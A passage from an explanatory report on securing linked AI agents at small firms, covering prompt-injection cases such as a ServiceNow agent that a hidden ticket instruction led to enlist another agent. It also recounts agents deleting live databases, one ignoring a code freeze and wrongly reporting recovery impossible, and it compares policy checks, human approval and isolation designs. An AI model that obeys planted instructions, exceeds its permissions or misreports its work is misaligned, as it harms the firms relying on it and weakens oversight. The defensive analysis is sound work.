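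Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among separate agents and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong results. Failed tasks increased only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. The study tested no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The wholesaler's system most resembles the last arrangement in the table, because its agents receive instructions from an orchestrator but also read one another's entries in the invoice records. That arrangement had by far the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting versions of the same information. It also made numerical errors worse, because rounding mistakes passed from agent to agent. As with the harmful requests that Hagag and colleagues tested, no arrangement was best for every task, so the wholesaler would have to compare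 designs on its own invoices.

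## Recorded incidents and the exposure of small firms

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers built the agents, chose the attack and harmed nobody. These laboratory demonstrations show that an effect is possible. A disclosed vulnerability is a weakness that someone has found in a product or service already in use, whether or not an attacker has exploited it. In an incident, victims lose data, money or working time. The strongest evidence about a firm like the wholesaler would be an incident at a small firm in which one agent affected another. None of these six cases from July 2025 to October 2026 fits that description.

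| Case | Kind | More than one agent involved? | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow's assistant, November 2025 | Disclosed weakness, shown in a researcher's own test | Yes | Nobody known |
| Moltbook, January 2026 | Disclosed vulnerability in a live service | Many agents used the site, but they did not cause the failure | Users whose data lay open |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Incident | No | Possibly over 700 organisations of unknown size |
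| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Incident | No | A small firm |
| Cursor and PocketOS, April 2026 | Incident | No | A small firm and its customers |
| Binance, October 2026 | Incident | Unclear | A very large firm |

### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. The agents in its AI assistant, Now Assist, can find one another and pass on parts of a task. AppOmni, which sells security for such platforms, found that an attacker could exploit this feature. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November.

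Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One categorised support tickets and the other could read and change records. Costello then used an account that could not open other people's tickets to create a ticket with an instruction hidden in its description. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise that ticket, it enlisted the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket. In other tests, agents gave administrator rights to an ordinary account and emailed the contents of records to an outsider.

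The attack crossed the boundary between the person who wrote the ticket and the administrator who had an agent read it. Now Assist's agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction, so they used the administrator's authority on behalf of someone with almost none, which is known as a confused deputy problem. This happened even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. The default settings also helped the attack by putting agents from the same channel into one team and making them visible to each other.

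The damage could extend to anything the team's tools could do. No technical control stopped it in the tests. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation, so customers have to change the settings themselves. AppOmni, which sells continuous monitoring, recommends it to customers. It also advises them to require a person's approval for tools that change records or send mail, and to keep harmless agents in separate teams from powerful ones.

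The MIT AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as risk research, not an incident. Costello did not report a comparison with a single agent that had both sets of tools, so the test cannot show whether splitting the tools between agents made the attack easier. It does show that the split gave no protection, because an agent that could not change records found another that could. The wholesaler's mail reader is in the same position with the supplier file.

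ServiceNow's customers are also not typical small firms. SecurityBrief reports that it serves 8,400 businesses, including a significant part of the Fortune 500.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and send each other private messages. Its founder had AI write the code and said publicly that he wrote none of it himself. In late January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists the exposed data, including login keys for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents.

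Moltbook made an ordinary database security mistake. It had not set the rules that decide who may see or alter each record, so the public could reach the data without any agent malfunctioning. The agents did make the consequences worse. Some had sent each other private messages containing OpenAI API keys, which are credentials that let a program use OpenAI's services, so the fault at Moltbook also exposed credentials for an unrelated company's services. An outsider could also have rewritten posts that thousands of agents would read, planting instructions for all of them at once. Wiz changed one post to confirm that this was possible.

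Moltbook's team finished closing the gaps about three hours after Wiz first made contact. This took four rounds of repairs, with more gaps discovered between rounds. Wiz describes no theft by an attacker, but the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had independently found the same fault, so others could have found it too.

The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and the site had no way to distinguish AI programs from people posing as them. A wholesaler whose purchasing agent dealt with outside agents would face the same uncertainty, since a message labelled as a supplier's agent's could come from anyone who had that agent's key.

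### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

Salesloft's sales software includes Drift, an AI chat agent. Drift connects to other services its users have, such as Salesforce, where firms keep customer records. To connect, Drift holds tokens, which are digital keys that let one service act inside another without logging in each time.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, written for Google and its security firm Mandiant, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The thefts ran from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

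Once the attackers had the tokens, they did not need to influence the chat agent. Salesforce accepted their requests because the tokens were valid. A token identified the application it belonged to but not the person using it, so the attackers could use the supplier's access to reach many customers' records at once.

The attackers then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, including cloud services. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google accounts. The damage was limited because the tokens gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, and not to others in the same company.

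Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, two days after the last activity that Larsen and colleagues dated, so the attackers may already have finished. Revoking the tokens also didn't protect data that had already been copied, so customers still had to search their records for any passwords staff had typed into them and replace each one.

If the wholesaler rented its five agents from a supplier, the supplier might hold the access tokens for the wholesaler's email, stock database and bank account. Someone who stole those tokens could bypass the agents, even if the payments agent worked perfectly.

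### Two small firms lose their databases

SaaStr is a media and events company for software businesses. In July 2025 its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from requests in plain language. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

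According to SaaStr, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. When some of the agent's queries returned nothing, it ran commands that destroyed the live records. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but the freeze existed only in the agent's instructions, and Replit's software did not enforce it.

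The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. SaaStr calls this lying but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may be enough to explain the error. SaaStr eventually recovered the data. heise's news report *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was only a demonstration, though its data was real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

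Within days, Replit announced separate databases for testing and live use. According to its current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, so a similar mistake should no longer reach live data by default. SaaStr welcomed the change but doubted that Replit, or any similar service, could enforce a true freeze on code changes.

SaaStr is close to the wholesaler in headcount. It had more than 20 full-time employees in 2020. It later had three people and 20 AI agents, according to SaaStr's *A real-world case study on AI transformation*. SaaStr is therefore a real example of a firm with several times as many agents as staff, although the deletion involved only one agent.

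Nine months after the Replit case, the separation between test and live data failed again, this time with an agent in the coding tool Cursor. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task on 24 April 2026 in the test environment of PocketOS, which supplies software that car rental companies use to run their business. The agent used an access token with far more permissions than the task required and deleted the live database and its backups with a single command.

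The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, so choosing a strong model did not prevent the accident. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to founder Jeremy Crane's account in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Crane and Railway, which hosted the database, have since said that the data is back.

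OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records operational chaos for PocketOS and its customers. A car rental company could be affected by such a failure without using any agents itself.

In both cases an agent with legitimate access deleted the data, and no attacker was involved. Both firms recovered their data, so the cases provide limited evidence about lasting damage. They do show that a single agent can stop a small firm's work, so merging the wholesaler's five agents into one would not by itself make the wholesaler safe.

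### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, after months of preparation. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's report on how they did it.

1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team.
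2. In September, a second engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded a "test assignment" containing malware onto a work computer.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two colleagues, one of them the engineer from June. On that engineer's machine they found a token for installing software on Binance's servers.
4. Nine days later they used the token to run a malicious script, and within four minutes five of the exchange's wallets had sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP. Other currencies followed.

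The AI tool mattered at the third step, where access to one employee's computer should not have led to control of two others. Neither Muncaster nor Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, explains how the tool did this, or whether it was an agent in the sense used here. The most cautious reading is that the tool had wide access to staff machines and accepted commands from whoever controlled an authorised computer. The theft also depended on malware, a deceived employee and a token with excessive permissions, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular.

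Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals and revoked the authorisation the attackers had used, but only after the money had gone. Constantin reports that Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. Binance also rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. In its first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance mentioned a compromised laptop but not the AI tool, so a count of AI incidents based on first statements would have omitted this one.

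Binance promised to cover customers' losses from its own money and a reserve fund. A small firm has no such fund and is unlikely to have staff who could reconstruct five months of an attacker's movements. But it could have the same weakness on a smaller scale, for example if an assistant installed on every office computer accepted commands from any of them and could run programs on the rest.

### The threats small firms already face

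Research on small firms' security is much older than research on agents. In *Cybersecurity Threats and Defensive Strategies for Small and Medium Firms*, Awan and Alam (2025) sorted 73 articles on the subject by topic to show what researchers had covered and where the gaps were. The main threats they identified were phishing (messages that trick people into giving access or information), other social engineering, insider threats, ransomware, malware, attacks that overload a service, and weak passwords.

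Awan and Alam call these threats the most prevalent for small firms, but they identified the threats by coding the content of articles. This method measures what researchers write about more directly than what happens in firms. Their main search terms covered cybersecurity and small firms but not AI or agents, so the absence of prompt injection from their main list does not mean small firms are safe from it.

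The list still fits the wholesaler well. The altered invoice is social engineering aimed at software instead of a clerk, and the fake job interview at Binance shows that old-fashioned deception of people can also open the way to an AI tool. The study's background section names several reasons why small firms find such threats hard to handle:

- They have little money for security and often no specialist on the staff.
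- They then depend on consultants or outside IT providers, but have trouble judging which ones are reliable.
- They seldom adopt published frameworks such as NIST's or the international standard ISO 27001, because these seem complicated and expensive.
- Owners and managers often give security a low priority.

Awan and Alam also cite research finding that small firms with an incident response plan spend less and get back to normal operations. This doesn't prove that the plan is the cause, since firms that write one may be better run in other ways. They also quote a figure that preventive measures may cut the chance of a successful attack by up to 70%, but this is an upper limit and doesn't help a firm choose which measure to buy.

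The six cases suggest which of the study's recommended practices would carry over to agents and where they would fall short.

| Practice | Relevant case | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Salesloft Drift | Little, because the stolen tokens worked without a new login |
| Privilege management | PocketOS | A token without the power to delete live data would have made the deletion impossible |
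| Secure backups | PocketOS | A copy beyond the reach of the agent's token would have survived |
| Staff training | Binance, ServiceNow | It might have stopped the engineer from opening the test assignment, but the ServiceNow administrator made a perfectly ordinary request |
| Supply chain visibility | Salesloft Drift | A list of connected services would have told customers which tokens to replace |

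Privilege management and backups look like the best investments here because they limit the damage from an agent's mistake, whatever its cause. Training does less, since employees can't spot a suspicious message that only an agent reads.

Security vendors have begun to write about small firms and agents together. *The SMB cybersecurity squeeze*, published on WeLiveSecurity by the antivirus company ESET, argues that AI opens new paths to company data and makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. It concludes that smaller firms need protection they have the time and expertise to operate. ESET sells such protection, but its conclusion agrees with Awan and Alam's account of firms without specialists.

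### What the record leaves out

Estimating the wholesaler's risk would require three figures for firms of its size: how many run linked agents, how many of those have had an incident, and what it cost them. None of the six cases provides any of these. The largest, the Salesloft thefts, has a count of potentially affected organisations but no breakdown by size, and the number of employees at PocketOS is unclear. General figures on cyberattacks against small firms cannot be used instead, because they combine firms that have agents with firms that don't.

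The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. The SaaStr and PocketOS incidents became known because the companies' founders described them on social media, where Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. An owner without an audience, or with customers to reassure, may have good reason to stay silent. A deleted database is also obvious within minutes, whereas if the wholesaler paid the altered invoice, it would probably discover the loss weeks later, when the real supplier asked for its money. It would then probably report the loss to the bank as invoice fraud, and nobody would need to record that an agent had approved the payment.

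The shortage of confirmed multi-agent incidents is only weak evidence that such systems are safe. Reid and colleagues found that few organisations had agents that deliberately coordinated with one another by mid-2026, so there were few systems in which a multi-agent failure could occur. A firm that had such a failure might also not recognise it from a plain log.

The best-documented harm to small firms so far comes from single agents with too much access. The ServiceNow test suggests that connected agents can fail in the same way when one agent reads the attacker's text and another has the excessive access.

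## Checking an action before it takes effect

At SaaStr and PocketOS, an agent requested a destructive action and the software behind it carried it out. A policy check is ordinary program code that allows or blocks an agent's request before it reaches the tool. Its designers assume that someone will eventually deceive the agent. David C similarly advises developers to focus on safeguards outside the language model that limit what the system can do, and not just try to keep malicious text away from the model. With such safeguards, the wholesaler no longer has to rely on its purchasing agent to spot a fraud, but it must make sure that nothing the agent requests can send money to a stranger.

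### The rules behind a policy check

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the main rules in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine if a privilege is misused. For example, the wholesaler's purchasing agent needs to read suppliers' bank details to compare them with invoices, but it doesn't need to change those details.

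Complete mediation means that the system checks authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority behind it may have changed. A "don't ask again" button relies on an earlier decision in the same way.

They also recommend refusing any action that no rule permits. If the wholesaler forgets to permit payments to a genuine supplier, the supplier will complain and the firm will correct the rule. If the firm instead lists forbidden actions and forgets one, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

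A task-bound, single-use approval applies these rules to one action. It might permit a transfer of €4,650 to a particular account for a particular invoice. It cannot be reused or applied to any other amount or account. The signed proofs that Zhu and colleagues tested were also tied to a particular action.

### The altered invoice meets the check

Suppose the wholesaler puts a policy check in front of its supplier file and its bank connection. One rule requires an employee to confirm new bank details with the supplier through another channel before they take effect. Another requires the account number on an invoice to match the supplier file before the firm pays.

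1. The mail reader creates the invoice record with the fraudster's account number and the explanation about a new bank. The check does not intervene, because creating records is the mail reader's job.
2. The purchasing agent believes the explanation and requests a change to the supplier file. The check looks for a confirmation, which only an employee's login can create. It finds none, refuses the change and adds the request to the office manager's list.
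3. The purchasing agent marks the invoice as approved anyway, and the payments agent requests the transfer. The check finds that the account numbers differ and issues no approval. The bank connection accepts no transfer without one.
4. The office manager calls the supplier, using the number in the signed contract, and learns that it has not changed banks. The manager rejects the new details, and the firm pays the old account.

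The phone call follows common advice on payment fraud. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise (BEC)* recommends verifying changes to account information through a secondary channel, and Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* warns against using contact details from the message itself. This advice was written for human clerks but applies equally to agents. The FBI lists $3 billion in losses from business email compromise for 2025.

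A policy check enforces its rules even when they are wrong or incomplete. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes this point about its own rules, distinguishing a policy that always gives the same answer from one that gives the right answer. *Agenra* (2026) describes a compromised directory that supplies a wrong address while the check correctly follows its rule for looking addresses up. If the fraudster's account number was already in the wholesaler's supplier file when the firm installed the check, later invoices with that number would pass.

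A firm of 20 people is also unlikely to write this code itself. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a method for automatically turning written policies into checks. Some similar systems still use a language model to interpret the rules during each task, which leaves part of the decision open to manipulation.

### How much the check has to examine

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares policy checks of different strictness with defences that rely on the model. The study ran 13 tasks containing planted instructions on two small open-weight models, with 156 attack attempts for each model and defence. The table shows the percentage of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal.

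| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 86 |
| Warning in the prompt | 65 | 55 |
| Marking outside text, plus a model that looks for attacks | 10 | 0 |
| Check that the tool is on an allowed list | 42 | 67 |
| Check of the tool's arguments, hardened against disguises | 9 | 22 |
| Check that the request fits the user's task | 1 | 8 |

With the strictest check in place, the two models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attempts, so the protection came from the check. A list of allowed tools would do little to protect the wholesaler, because the fraud uses the bank connection exactly as the payments agent normally does.

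All the attacks that passed the strictest check came from one task, in which the agent put a false statement into a report it had permission to write. The mail reader's misleading summary is the same kind of action, so a check on the mail reader would let it through. The wholesaler therefore needs a later check on what the other agents do with the summary.

On the larger model, marking outside text and looking for attacks worked even better than the strictest check. The model completed 99% of harmless tasks with or without that check. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Aljumaily and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Both models are also small and old by late 2026 standards, so the attack rates are a poor guide to those for a current commercial agent.

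### A test with a compromised reviewer

A multi-agent system often has one agent review another's work before a third acts on it. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reviewer fails. They built a four-agent system in LangGraph, in which a Supervisor passed on the task, a Researcher gathered information, a Validator reviewed the request and an Executor carried it out. Only the Researcher and the Validator used a language model, Gemma 4 31B, while the other two were ordinary programs.

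The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, that acted on a database of 1,000 email records. They ran each task with three seeds (starting values for a model's random choices), giving 180 trials per condition. The Executor's policy check required a signed, single-use approval for the task and separately consulted a written policy on which actions were permitted.

In the first attack, which poisoned shared memory, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. In the second, the Researcher agent retrieved a document claiming that someone had already approved the task. The researchers later added a filter that removed such claims before they reached the Validator.

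| Attack | Policy check | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks where the review failed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | Off | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Poisoned memory | On | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0 | 0 | 59.3 |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0 | 0 | 49.1 |
| Forged approval, with filter | On | 0 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

With poisoned memory, every unsafe task went through when the check was off and none did when it was on, although the Validator was equally compromised in both cases. With the check on, a firm that counted only harmful actions would have seen a perfect result and missed the compromised agent. Safin and colleagues therefore measure failed reviews separately.

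The forged approvals made the Validator so strict that it rejected about half of the legitimate tasks. An attacker could use this to stop a firm's work without stealing anything. The policy check did not cause the apparent improvement in the rejection rate from 59.3% to 49.1%, because it can only block tasks that the Validator has already approved. The Validator's decisions varied between runs, and the 95% interval for the lower figure is 28.1% to 70.0%.

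The filter, an extra call to the same model, cut wrongly blocked tasks from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator then approved a few unsafe tasks, perhaps because the obvious warning sign was gone, but the policy check stopped all of them.

Safin and colleagues also tested the two parts of the check separately, giving the attacker the secret key used to sign approvals. Signatures alone gave no protection, while the written policy alone stopped every unsafe action. Signatures can still be useful against an attacker without the key, but they did not test this. They used a single seed, but more seeds would probably have changed little because neither the forged approvals nor the check involved a model.

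The 100% and 0% figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers built in the compromise by replacing the Validator, so the experiment does not measure how often poisoned memory would deceive a real one. The main policy also copied the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe, so it would block every unsafe task as long as the code worked.

To address this, the researchers wrote a second policy that did not use the labels, and it also let no unsafe action through. But the same team had written the tasks, and the new policy matched the labels on all 60. A small firm's rules would have gaps that this test could not reveal. The second policy was based only on the type of action and the resources involved, so a similar policy at the wholesaler would allow the fraudulent payment as an ordinary transfer to a supplier. The wholesaler's check also has to cover the account number.

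### Permissions that shrink as trust falls

The checks described so far apply the same rules whether or not an agent has recently been reliable. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra et al., 2026) proposes reducing an agent's permissions when its record gets worse. The design responds to the "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox" of Xu et al., whose agents disclosed more when told to trust a colleague.

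The system scores each agent on five layers: whether its information is reliable, whether it behaves cooperatively, whether it keeps to its role, and its social and institutional accountability. Each score rises when the agent passes a test and falls when it fails one. If an agent passes a share ρ of its tests and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, its score settles at

T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

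With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its tests gets 0.75, while one that passes 30% gets about 0.13. A low score in a basic layer, such as reliable information, also lowers the scores of the layers that depend on it. The system combines the five layer scores into one that stays close to the lowest. Each permission requires a minimum score, and the system withdraws the permission as soon as the agent's score falls below that minimum.

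Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent's good behaviour cannot make up for a collapse in its reliability. If the reliability score falls to δ, the combined score cannot exceed κδ, where κ depends on how the layers are weighted. With equal weights and the setting used in the paper's simulation, κ is about 1.31. An agent with a reliability score of 0.13 could score at most 0.17 overall, however cooperative it seemed, and would lose any permission that required a higher score.

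The proof assumes that the tests detect the collapse. The wholesaler could test its purchasing agent by comparing the agent's invoice checks with those of a plain program, but an agent that had been right for months would still have a high score when the altered invoice arrived. The score would fall only after someone discovered the mistake.

The empirical evidence comes from a simulation of one agent, with random numbers in place of test results. It involved no language model, tools or second agent. After the simulated agent became unreliable, it lost its permission within 3.1 interactions on average.

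That speed may be a warning sign that an honest agent could lose its permissions after a little bad luck. The formula for updating scores would lower reliability only from 0.75 to about 0.7 in three interactions, so the combined score must already have been close to the cut-off of 0.55. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often honest agents lost their permissions this way.

### When a person approves

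A person can decide cases that the rules do not settle, but the decision depends on what they see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who sees only the last step.

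| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the final improvement could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For the wholesaler, a useful request would include the facts that the change redirects all future payments to the supplier and that the new account number came from an email. In a multi-agent system, that information may be missing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an approval screen can show one agent's general aim but hide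 the payment another agent will make.

Repeated approval requests make people pay less attention to what they approve, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe as approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Other users switch the prompts off, so the agent acts without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

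Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

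Anthropic sells the product that contains this classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. The classifier can also misjudge an action, unlike a fixed rule about bank accounts. Willison accepts that it is better than constant prompts but notes that it would still have missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

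Human approval is also a weak safeguard on its own, because a compromised agent can keep submitting requests. If a reviewer misses one harmful request in ten, the chance that at least one of ten such requests gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a reviewer with no policy check eventually approved a severe action in every case. Limiting the agent to one approval request per task reduced this to 17.3% of cases. With the strictest policy check, no severe action got through even without a reviewer, and adding human review reduced the remaining minor harm. These figures depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave.

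The wholesaler could therefore let its policy check handle routine invoices and ask a person only about rare, consequential requests, such as adding new bank details. If nobody answers a request in time, the system should refuse it. Otherwise an attacker could send one on a Friday evening, when nobody is there to review it, and have it approved by default.

### When the requester is also the approver

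In a very small firm, the owner who tells the agents to clear the week's invoices may also receive their approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues identify this double role as a problem, because the user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Anthropic's testers were also trying to finish a task when the dangerous command appeared. The volunteers in Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues' experiment only had to review requests, and even those who saw the shortest description refused 45% of the unsafe ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in refusals to the double role, but the owner's situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

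Provident Bank advises businesses to have two people approve payments and changes to supplier accounts where possible. An owner who works alone would need someone outside the firm to give the second approval. Saltzer and Schroeder's version of the two-key rule is more flexible, because different programs or organisations can hold the keys. The policy check could hold one key by refusing new bank details until the owner has recorded a call to the supplier. The supplier in effect holds the other, because it can confirm on that call whether it has changed banks.

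## Separating agents, data and memory

A policy check blocks a harmful request after an agent has been misled. Isolation works earlier, by limiting which text, values and stored notes can reach an agent and what they can influence. With good isolation, the wholesaler's purchasing agent would never read the fraudster's explanation of the new bank account.

### Five boundaries

Jing and colleagues sort research on agent safety by the boundary where isolation first fails.

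| Boundary | What isolation requires | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A request stays a request | An employee cannot talk the payments agent out of its limit |
| Agent and tool | A tool's output does not become an instruction | A comment in the stock database cannot start an order |
| Agent and execution | A decision does not take effect unchecked | A transfer waits for the policy check |
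| Agent and agent | One agent's message does not control another | The mail reader's summary cannot authorise a new bank account |
| System and environment | Outside content stays something to read | A supplier's email cannot command the mail reader |

Each boundary needs a contract that limits how much trust, authority, capability and stored information may cross it. Isolation fails only when something exceeds those limits. The mail reader may therefore pass on the new account number as a claim by the sender, but isolation fails if the purchasing agent treats that claim as a reason to edit the supplier file.

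False claims can spread through messages and shared memory, which makes them much harder to undo than in a single-agent system. Jing and colleagues suggest that giving agents separate memories and privileges, and monitoring the links between them, may be a more durable defence than filtering prompts. This is a judgement from their reading of the literature, which they find covers isolation between agents less systematically than user input and outside content.

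### A reader without tools

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider general-purpose agents built on current language models unlikely to offer reliable security. They propose six restricted designs, based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with consequences. The simplest design lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. This protects the agent from instructions injected into documents, but also prevents it from doing work that requires reading them, such as processing invoices.

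A more useful design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees outside text.
2. When the task involves a document, the privileged model has a quarantined model read it. The quarantined model has no tools.
3. An ordinary program stores the result under a name, such as "invoice amount".
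4. The privileged model uses that name in a tool call, and the program fills in the value only when it runs the call.

An email that orders a payment then has no direct effect, because the model that can make payments does not read it. The email can still make the quarantined model, which reads it, return a wrong value. A firm can reduce this risk by restricting that model's answers to a fixed form. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounts department. A separate reader examines each file and answers only yes or no, so a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice but cannot affect the other files.

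A fixed form would not stop the altered invoice. The fraudster's account number is a perfectly valid account number.

### A plan made before reading

An agent can also commit to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. If a user asked it to send today's schedule to their boss, it would plan to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry could change the text of that email, but it could not add a second email or change the recipient. If the agent writes its plan as a program, it can also include loops and conditions.

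The drawback is that the agent cannot respond to what it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to matter little for an email assistant, since outside mail should rarely determine which actions it takes. It matters more when an agent answers questions from a database, because the agent can no longer look at the results and decide whether it needs another query.

### Tracking where data came from

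*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that combines the two models and the fixed program with labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these labels as a record, attached to every value, of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, program code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

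The labels serve two purposes, which *SPA* (2026) calls confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality rules would stop the wholesaler's agents from sending one supplier's prices to another. Integrity rules would prevent an emailed account number from determining where a payment goes.

Software can also check the plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL converts the plan into a map of possible steps and tests every path through it against rules, such as a ban on payments to a recipient taken from untrusted text. If a path breaks a rule, the model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

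Labels have to spread when agents combine data. In the system that *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes, a summary of two records can leave the system only with permission for both. But a result can also pick up labels from inputs that contributed nothing to it, which *Sightline* (2026) calls "label creep". If the mail reader summarised a morning's mail at once, a genuine delivery date would carry the same labels as the fraudster's message. *Sightline* reduces the problem by estimating which inputs affected the result.

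*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports the test most relevant to the altered invoice. Attackers manipulated the data agents relied on instead of giving them new instructions.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| CaMeL's two models, without data tracking | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with data tracking and policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

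Strict tracking also covers indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value determines which step comes next. Ordinary tracking added very little to the two-model split. The zero result also required precise policies, and complete policies are much harder to write for a real business than for a benchmark.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports an equally sharp trade-off between security and task completion. In a rerun of CaMeL without policies, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

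One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was a payment directed by a document, and CaMeL's designers placed such cases outside the threats it covers. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that the same few failures remained in four independently built systems, and argues that these mark a limit of information-flow defences in general. The wholesaler would meet this limit in its daily work. If its policy lets an invoice name the account to pay, paying the fraudster doesn't violate the policy, so the wholesaler would still need its rule that an employee confirms new bank details.

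### When protected agents talk to each other

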